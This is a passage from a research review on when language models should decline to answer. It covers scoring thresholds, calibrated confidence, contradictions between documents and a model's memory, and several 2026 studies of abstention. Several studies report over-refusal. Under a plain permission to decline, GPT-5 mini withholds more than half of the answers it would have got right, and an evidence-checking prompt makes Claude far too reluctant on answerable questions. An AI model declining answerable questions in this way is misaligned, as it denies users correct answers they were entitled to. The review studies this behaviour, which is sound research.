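In the artificial version of the dam question, the probability of 1971 is 0.80 given the registry and the two blogs. If a wrong year loses one point, the threshold for answering is 0.5, and answering 1971 scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average. If a wrong year loses nine points, perhaps because an engineer will use it in a safety report, the threshold rises to 0.9. Answering then loses a point on average (0.8 − 9 × 0.2 = −1.0), so the model should decline.

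The rule uses only the top probability, so a distribution and a single score lead to different decisions only when their top probabilities fall on opposite sides of the threshold, which often happens. On MedXpertQA, Qwen3-4B's average confidence was about 0.97 with a single score and 0.64 with a distribution. With a threshold of 0.9, a program would accept an answer at the first confidence and reject it at the second. Rejecting is better here because most of the answers were wrong. With a threshold of 0.5, the program would accept the answer in both cases and usually lose points.

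Asking for a distribution can therefore increase abstention even if the model itself never declines to answer. Whether that helps depends on calibration. On easy questions, where distributions sometimes made good models underconfident, the same program would discard correct answers.

### What a conflict adds to the rule

When a document contradicts what a model has learned, two candidate answers compete, and the threshold is useful only if both have sound probabilities. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, work out what a system needs in this situation. They give one point for a right answer, deduct one for a wrong answer and give nothing for declining, so the threshold is one half. The system needs to know the probability of the more likely candidate as well as which one it is, because it should decline at 0.45 and answer at 0.85. It also needs to know how often the supplied documents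 (the "context") are right.

A system that always repeats the context earns f − (1 − f) = 2f − 1 points per question, where f is the share of contexts that are right. That is 0.8 points when 90% of contexts are right and −0.5 when 25% are. A system that ignores the context and is right 60% of the time from memory earns 0.2 points in both settings. Someone who knew f would follow the context when f is above 0.6 and rely on memory when it is below. Pham and Tran prove more generally that the score of any rule that ignores f follows a straight line as f changes, while the best achievable score follows a curve that never falls below any of those lines.

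Detecting a conflict doesn't reveal which side is right. An existing method, AdaCAD, compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without the context, and gives the context more weight when they differ more. When Llama 3.1 8B received wrong contexts, this weight averaged 0.375 on questions it could answer from memory and 0.367 on questions it couldn't, so the weight didn't indicate which source to trust.

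Llama abstained much less often with AdaCAD. On 267 questions that it could answer from memory but that came with a wrong context, Llama declined about two thirds of the time with a plain prompt. AdaCAD turned most of those abstentions into errors, raising the rate of wrong answers from 19.9% to 69.7%. Llama was right on only 11% to 13% of the questions with either method.

Pham and Tran's own system adjusts for the share of right contexts. It multiplies the odds of any answer taken from the context by

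[f / (1 − f)] / [f₀ / (1 − f₀)]

where f₀ is the share in its training data, 0.25. Suppose the system gives the context's answer a probability of 0.40 at that share. It will decline. If the same document comes from a collection in which three contexts in four are right, the factor is 3 divided by one third, or 9. The odds rise from 0.67 to 6 and the probability to 0.86, so the system answers. The models' general preference for government agencies over social media users is no substitute for this figure, because it doesn't change with the collection.

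Pham and Tran built a benchmark called GRACE to test the system. It keeps each question fixed and changes only the facts supplied from Wikidata, a public database. The facts are correct, incomplete, wrong, or a mixture of correct and wrong. The mixture creates a conflict between sources, while wrong facts alone conflict with the model's memory.

GRACE first has the model write down what it knows in six separate runs, and a small trained network estimates how reliable each note is. The model then reports what the context says and what it knows itself. Finally, a trained classifier assigns a probability to each of up to four candidate answers. Because these probabilities come from programs trained on questions with known answers, GRACE shows what a good decision requires but not whether asking a model for a distribution would provide it.

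When one in four contexts was right, the system scored 45.3 points per 100 questions with Qwen3.5-35B and 35.0 with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 29.4 and 27.5 for the best existing method. When half the contexts were right, it led by 21.3 points with Qwen and 4.4 with Llama, and the lead disappeared as the share of right contexts approached one. Declining to answer when no candidate's probability exceeded one half added 3.0 to 5.9 points compared with always answering. These tests gave the system the true share of right contexts, which an ordinary user would have to guess. Its calibration worsened steadily as the assumed share moved away from the true one.

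The results were much weaker on questions unlike those used in training. On ClashEval, a benchmark in which 89% of the documents contain an altered fact, the system scored −29.1 with Llama. That was 11.1 points better than a plain prompt, but declining every question would have scored zero. The researchers set the assumed share of correct documents at 25% in advance, more than twice the true share, and the classifier gave an average probability of 0.49 to answers that were right 18% of the time. On questions about housing law, where the model's answers from its own knowledge were wrong 60% of the time, the system scored 2.0 with Qwen, compared with 11.4 for a plain prompt.

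### A confidence score against an answer-only prompt

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) reports the comparison closest to this section's question. Its benchmark, MM-AQA, has 2,079 questions about images and document pages. In about 45% of them, the researchers removed or corrupted the evidence, rewrote the question or added a contradiction, so the model should decline to answer. One part, Abstain-MMMU, has 300 answerable and 253 unanswerable questions in science, engineering and medicine.

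Three models answered with a short explanation but no confidence rating (an answer-only prompt). In a second condition, they also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Neither prompt mentioned the option to decline. Separately, the researchers added a strongly worded instruction to say "I don't know" when unsure, which warned that mistakes could have extreme consequences and even that the user would go to prison for them.

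Each cell gives the percentage of answerable questions that the model got right, then the percentage of unanswerable questions that it correctly declined.

| Abstain-MMMU | Answer only | Score from 1 to 5 | Instruction to abstain | Score and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.7 / 1.2 | 57.7 / 26.6 | 59.7 / 41.7 | 56.7 / 56.7 |
| GPT-5 | 68.3 / 4.9 | 62.8 / 39.0 | 61.8 / 37.2 | 60.8 / 42.3 |
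| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 50.0 / 4.0 | 49.0 / 8.3 | 47.3 / 18.2 | 46.7 / 22.5 |

When models were also asked for a confidence score, the measured rate of correct abstention rose from 1.2% to 26.6% for Claude and from 4.9% to 39.0% for GPT-5. But in that condition, Madhusudhan and colleagues counted any answer with a confidence of 3 or lower as an abstention. Some of these abstentions may therefore have been full answers, such as a voltage for a circuit too blurred to read, that a program then discarded.

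For Claude, the published cut-offs give an idea of how much the rule contributed:

| Discard answers rated | Answerable questions right | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.7% | 5.5% |
| 1 or 2 | 59.3% | 14.2% |
| 1 to 3 | 57.7% | 26.5% |
| 1 to 4 | 47.7% | 58.9% |

With the lowest cut-off, Claude's own refusals and its answers rated 1 together made up only 5.5% of the 253 unanswerable questions. Assuming the counts include refusals in words, Claude itself declined at most 14 questions, compared with three under the answer-only prompt. The rest of the increase depends on where the researchers put the cut-off. They chose 3 because it worked best across these same questions, so the result is probably somewhat better than a user would get on new ones.

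The scores did help distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. With a cut-off of 3, Claude declined 26.6% of the unanswerable questions but only about 8% of the answerable ones, as calculated from the overall abstention rates. GPT-5 declined 39.0% of the unanswerable questions and, by the same calculation, about 14% of the answerable ones. It got only 5.5 percentage points fewer answerable questions right than with the answer-only prompt, so many of the answers it withheld were probably wrong anyway.

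The instruction led to more correct abstention than the score did for Claude and Qwen, and about the same amount for GPT-5. The instruction needs no cut-off, because the models decline in their own words. Asking only for step-by-step reasoning had no such effect (correct abstention was between 1.6% and 4.8%), so extra writing before the answer doesn't explain the change.

On long documents, which make up the rest of the benchmark, the score reduced accuracy less. Correct abstention rose from 17.0% to 52.8% for Claude, from 2.0% to 58.6% for GPT-5 and from 3.6% to 13.6% for Qwen, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by no more than 1.2 points. With the instruction, correct abstention was 71.2% for Claude, 53.5% for GPT-5 and 37.9% for Qwen.

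Claude did best on Abstain-MMMU when the prompt told it to list which evidence was present and which was missing before deciding. It declined 62.8% of the unanswerable questions and got 64.3% of the answerable ones right, slightly more than with the answer-only prompt. On long documents, the same prompt raised correct abstention to 82.8% but cut accuracy on answerable questions to 46.4%. Checking the evidence first can work better than rating the answer afterwards, but it can also make a model far too reluctant to answer.

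All of this concerns one score for one answer. A distribution might lower the top number further and lead the same program to discard more answers. It might also handle missing evidence badly, because "None of the above" means that the answer isn't listed, not that the question has no answer. Only a test of the third prompt would settle whether either happens.

### Contradictory documents

Madhusudhan and colleagues included 85 document questions with a planted contradiction. They left the document intact and added a note, written by a language model, that contradicted it. Claude declined these far less often than other unanswerable questions. With the instruction to abstain and step-by-step reasoning, the results were:

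| Change to the document or question | Number of questions | Declined by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence removed | 354 | 86.4% |
| Evidence corrupted | 196 | 71.4% |
| Question outside the document's scope | 54 | 64.8% |
| Contradictory note added | 85 | 37.6% |

Filtering by confidence score also worked less well when the document contained a contradictory note. Discarding every answer that Claude rated 4 or lower removed 76.6% of the answers to unanswerable document questions overall, but only 34.1% of those with a contradictory note. The researchers published no matching figure for the answer-only prompt on these items, so it is unknown how much difference the score made.

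These results suggest that a model readily detects a hidden page but tries to reconcile contradictory evidence. Claude's rate may also be low because the benchmark gives credit only for a refusal. The original document was correct, but a model that answered from it and treated the added note as unreliable would lose credit. In the dam example, a careful reader who trusts the registry over a blog would answer 1971, which the benchmark would count as a failure to abstain. Claude abstained in 37.6% of cases, but some of its answers in the other 62.4% may have been reasonable.

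### Models decline the answers they are least sure of

A model can use its confidence to decide whether to answer without stating that confidence. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. Four models (GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model) answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The researchers recorded the token probability of each answer and, in a separate request, a verbal confidence label. They then gave the models the same questions with a fifth option, to decline. They warned in the prompt that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

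A model's confidence in the first run predicted which questions it declined to answer in the second. The effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of the other factors the researchers tested, such as how much relevant text a search could find. The researchers did not ask for confidence in the second run, so the models must have based their decisions on information they already had.

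To test whether confidence caused the abstentions, the researchers altered Gemma's internal activity. They took its average activity over 25 high-confidence questions and subtracted the average over 25 low-confidence ones. Adding this difference while Gemma processed a question made it decline less often, and subtracting it made it decline more often.

The verbal labels also helped predict abstention after the researchers controlled for token probabilities, although the labels were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. This fits Kumaran's finding that a stated score partly measures how ready a model is to stand by its answer. A stated score may therefore be better at predicting whether a model will abstain than at showing whether it should.

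The researchers left Llama 3.1 70B out of these analyses because it declined only 4% of the questions, so their conclusions are less informative about models that rarely decline.

### Models respond weakly to the cost of an error

A model's confidence may determine which answers it withholds without making it withhold more when the penalty for errors is higher. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models how their answers would be scored. A right answer earned one point, declining earned none, and the penalty for a wrong answer ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. The models either gave an answer with a numerical confidence or declined. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, and from two easier sets.

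Abstention rates and stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose. The table covers Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 points or more. A decision matches the model's stated confidence if it follows the c/(1 + c) rule. The researchers divided each score by 1 + c to make scores comparable across penalties. Declining every question would score zero.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that match it | Score from own decisions | Score with the rule applied by a program |
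|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.67 | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.51 | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 0.76 | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |

When the penalty for a wrong answer is 10, a model should answer only if its confidence is above 0.91. GPT-5 nano's average stated confidence was 0.51, yet it broke this rule in four fifths of its decisions. Models answered even when their stated confidence was too low, and explicitly telling them to use that confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

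This is compatible with the Google DeepMind results, because one study compared questions under a fixed prompt and the other compared penalties on the same kind of questions. Suppose a model declines whenever its confidence is below 0.4, whatever the penalty. It will decline the questions it is least sure of, as in the experiment with four options. But when the penalty rises from one point to nine, it will keep declining the same questions, even though the right cut-off rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

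In a later part of the Google DeepMind experiment, the prompt told models to choose an answer, rate their confidence and decline if the rating fell below a stated threshold. The models did decline more as the threshold rose. Wang, Zhou and colleagues gave only the penalty and left the models to work out the threshold. Stating the threshold and the steps seems to help, though not enough to make the decisions exact. GPT-4o declined 47% of the questions when the threshold was 10%. It should have answered all of them, because a random guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right.

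### A threshold in the prompt

The size of the model and the wording of the prompt probably matter too. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, stated the threshold, t, directly to 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer earned 0, and declining earned t, so a model should answer only if its probability of being right is above t. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of one point in the earlier rule, 0.75 to three points, and 0.9 to nine.

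Moon tested the models with this rule, with the extra line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", with both, and with neither. The table shows the average share of 500 short factual questions that the models declined to answer.

| Prompt | No scoring rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

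The line naming the reply "I abstain" affected abstention far more than the threshold did. At a threshold of 0.75, adding the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention or left it unchanged, but abstention fell by 0.8 points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. Without the line, one model's decisions on 40% of questions were inconsistent with any fixed belief, such as declining at a low threshold and answering at a higher one.

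Smaller changes in wording also affected abstention. At a threshold of 0.75, one paraphrase of the rule produced 35% abstention and another produced 10%. Permission to abstain, with no threshold, produced 55%. Such effects could easily confound a comparison between an answer-only prompt and a distribution prompt. If only one of the prompts mentioned uncertainty or allowed the model to decline, that wording, rather than writing probabilities, might raise abstention.

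The models might have ignored the threshold because they had no usable estimate of their own chances. To test this, Moon showed them their own answer, told them the probability that it was correct and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Two of the larger models tested separately, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. When these two had to judge their own answers instead, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. Giving a model a good probability therefore doesn't ensure that the model will act on it.

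Training did not reliably fix this. After training on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, OLMo 3 7B answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, though it should have answered more at the lower threshold. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but more than 93% when Moon also asked it to reply in a few words. After training on four thresholds, the model answered less often as the threshold rose, as it should, but it still stopped abstaining when asked for a short reply.

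Moon's models are small, and the results may not hold for frontier models. In an earlier case study that Moon describes, four frontier models did decline to answer more often as a stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored worse than a model that declined every question.

### Paying a model to decline

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) used a prompt that asked for confidence, stated the points for each outcome, and listed principles such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and declining earned 0.4. An answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 points on average, so answering beats declining only if p is above 0.7.

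After each refusal, the researchers made the model guess anyway. This showed whether it had declined questions it would have got wrong or had withheld correct answers. They summarized the result as

targeting = share of wrong answers withheld + share of right answers given − 1

A model that declines at random scores 0, and one that declines only when it would have answered wrongly scores 1. The table gives results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a question set that covers many obscure facts.

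| Prompt or rule | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong | Targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only prompt | 97% | 53.3% | 0.044 |
| Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29.0% | 22.0% | 0.345 |
| Program withholds the lowest confidence scores | 56.4% | 32.3% | 0.482 |
| I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 0.444 |

Simply permitting GPT-5 mini to decline made it withhold more than half of the answers it would have got right, while I-CALM made it withhold about a fifth. For this model, a program that used the confidence scores did slightly better than I-CALM while answering the same number of questions. Averaged over three models, I-CALM's targeting was 28.7% better than that of the strongest rule that answered the same number of questions.

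GPT-5 mini declined almost half of these questions, but on Humanity's Last Exam, whether it answered depended little on its own confidence. The questions differ greatly, and so do the prompts, since Zong and colleagues rewarded the model for declining, while Wang, Zhou and colleagues only let it avoid a penalty. When Zong and colleagues tested the parts of their prompt, the announced reward for declining had the largest effect on selective answering. Moon suggests that whether the prompt rewards declining may matter more than the size of the reward, which would also explain why raising the threshold had so little effect on the small models.

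Zong and colleagues report that asking for a numerical confidence, combined with the rest of the prompt, kept models from declining indiscriminately. Asking for confidence may therefore make models decline more or less often, depending on what else the prompt contains.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model doesn't use its stated confidence to decide whether to answer or decline, a program can do so for it. In the study by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, this improved every model's score on Humanity's Last Exam, but all ten still did worse than if the program had declined every question. Their scores were below zero because their stated confidence was too high.

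Moon tried the same approach with corrected probabilities. Each model first answered under an instruction never to abstain. In a new chat, it judged whether that answer was correct, and Moon used the token probability of its verdict. Moon corrected these probabilities using questions with known answers, then kept only the answers whose corrected probability was above the threshold. The table compares this with the prompt that offered "I abstain". Each cell gives the share of questions answered, then the accuracy of those answers.

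| Threshold | Model decides, prompt offers "I abstain" | Program decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% / 82% | 46% / 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% / 84% | 17% / 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% / 81% | 4% / 89% |

The program answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, unlike the models. Its clearest advantage was at a threshold of 0.5, where the models declined many questions they had a good chance of getting right. At 0.75 and 0.9, the two approaches earned nearly the same number of points.

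The correction has to suit the questions it is applied to. Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to the more obscure questions of PopQA. At a threshold of 0.75, the program answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than if it had declined them all. The uncorrected probabilities also scored worse than declining every question. A stated distribution would need the same check before a program could use its top probability. For conflicting documents, the test questions would need a mix of reliable and unreliable sources similar to the mix in actual use.
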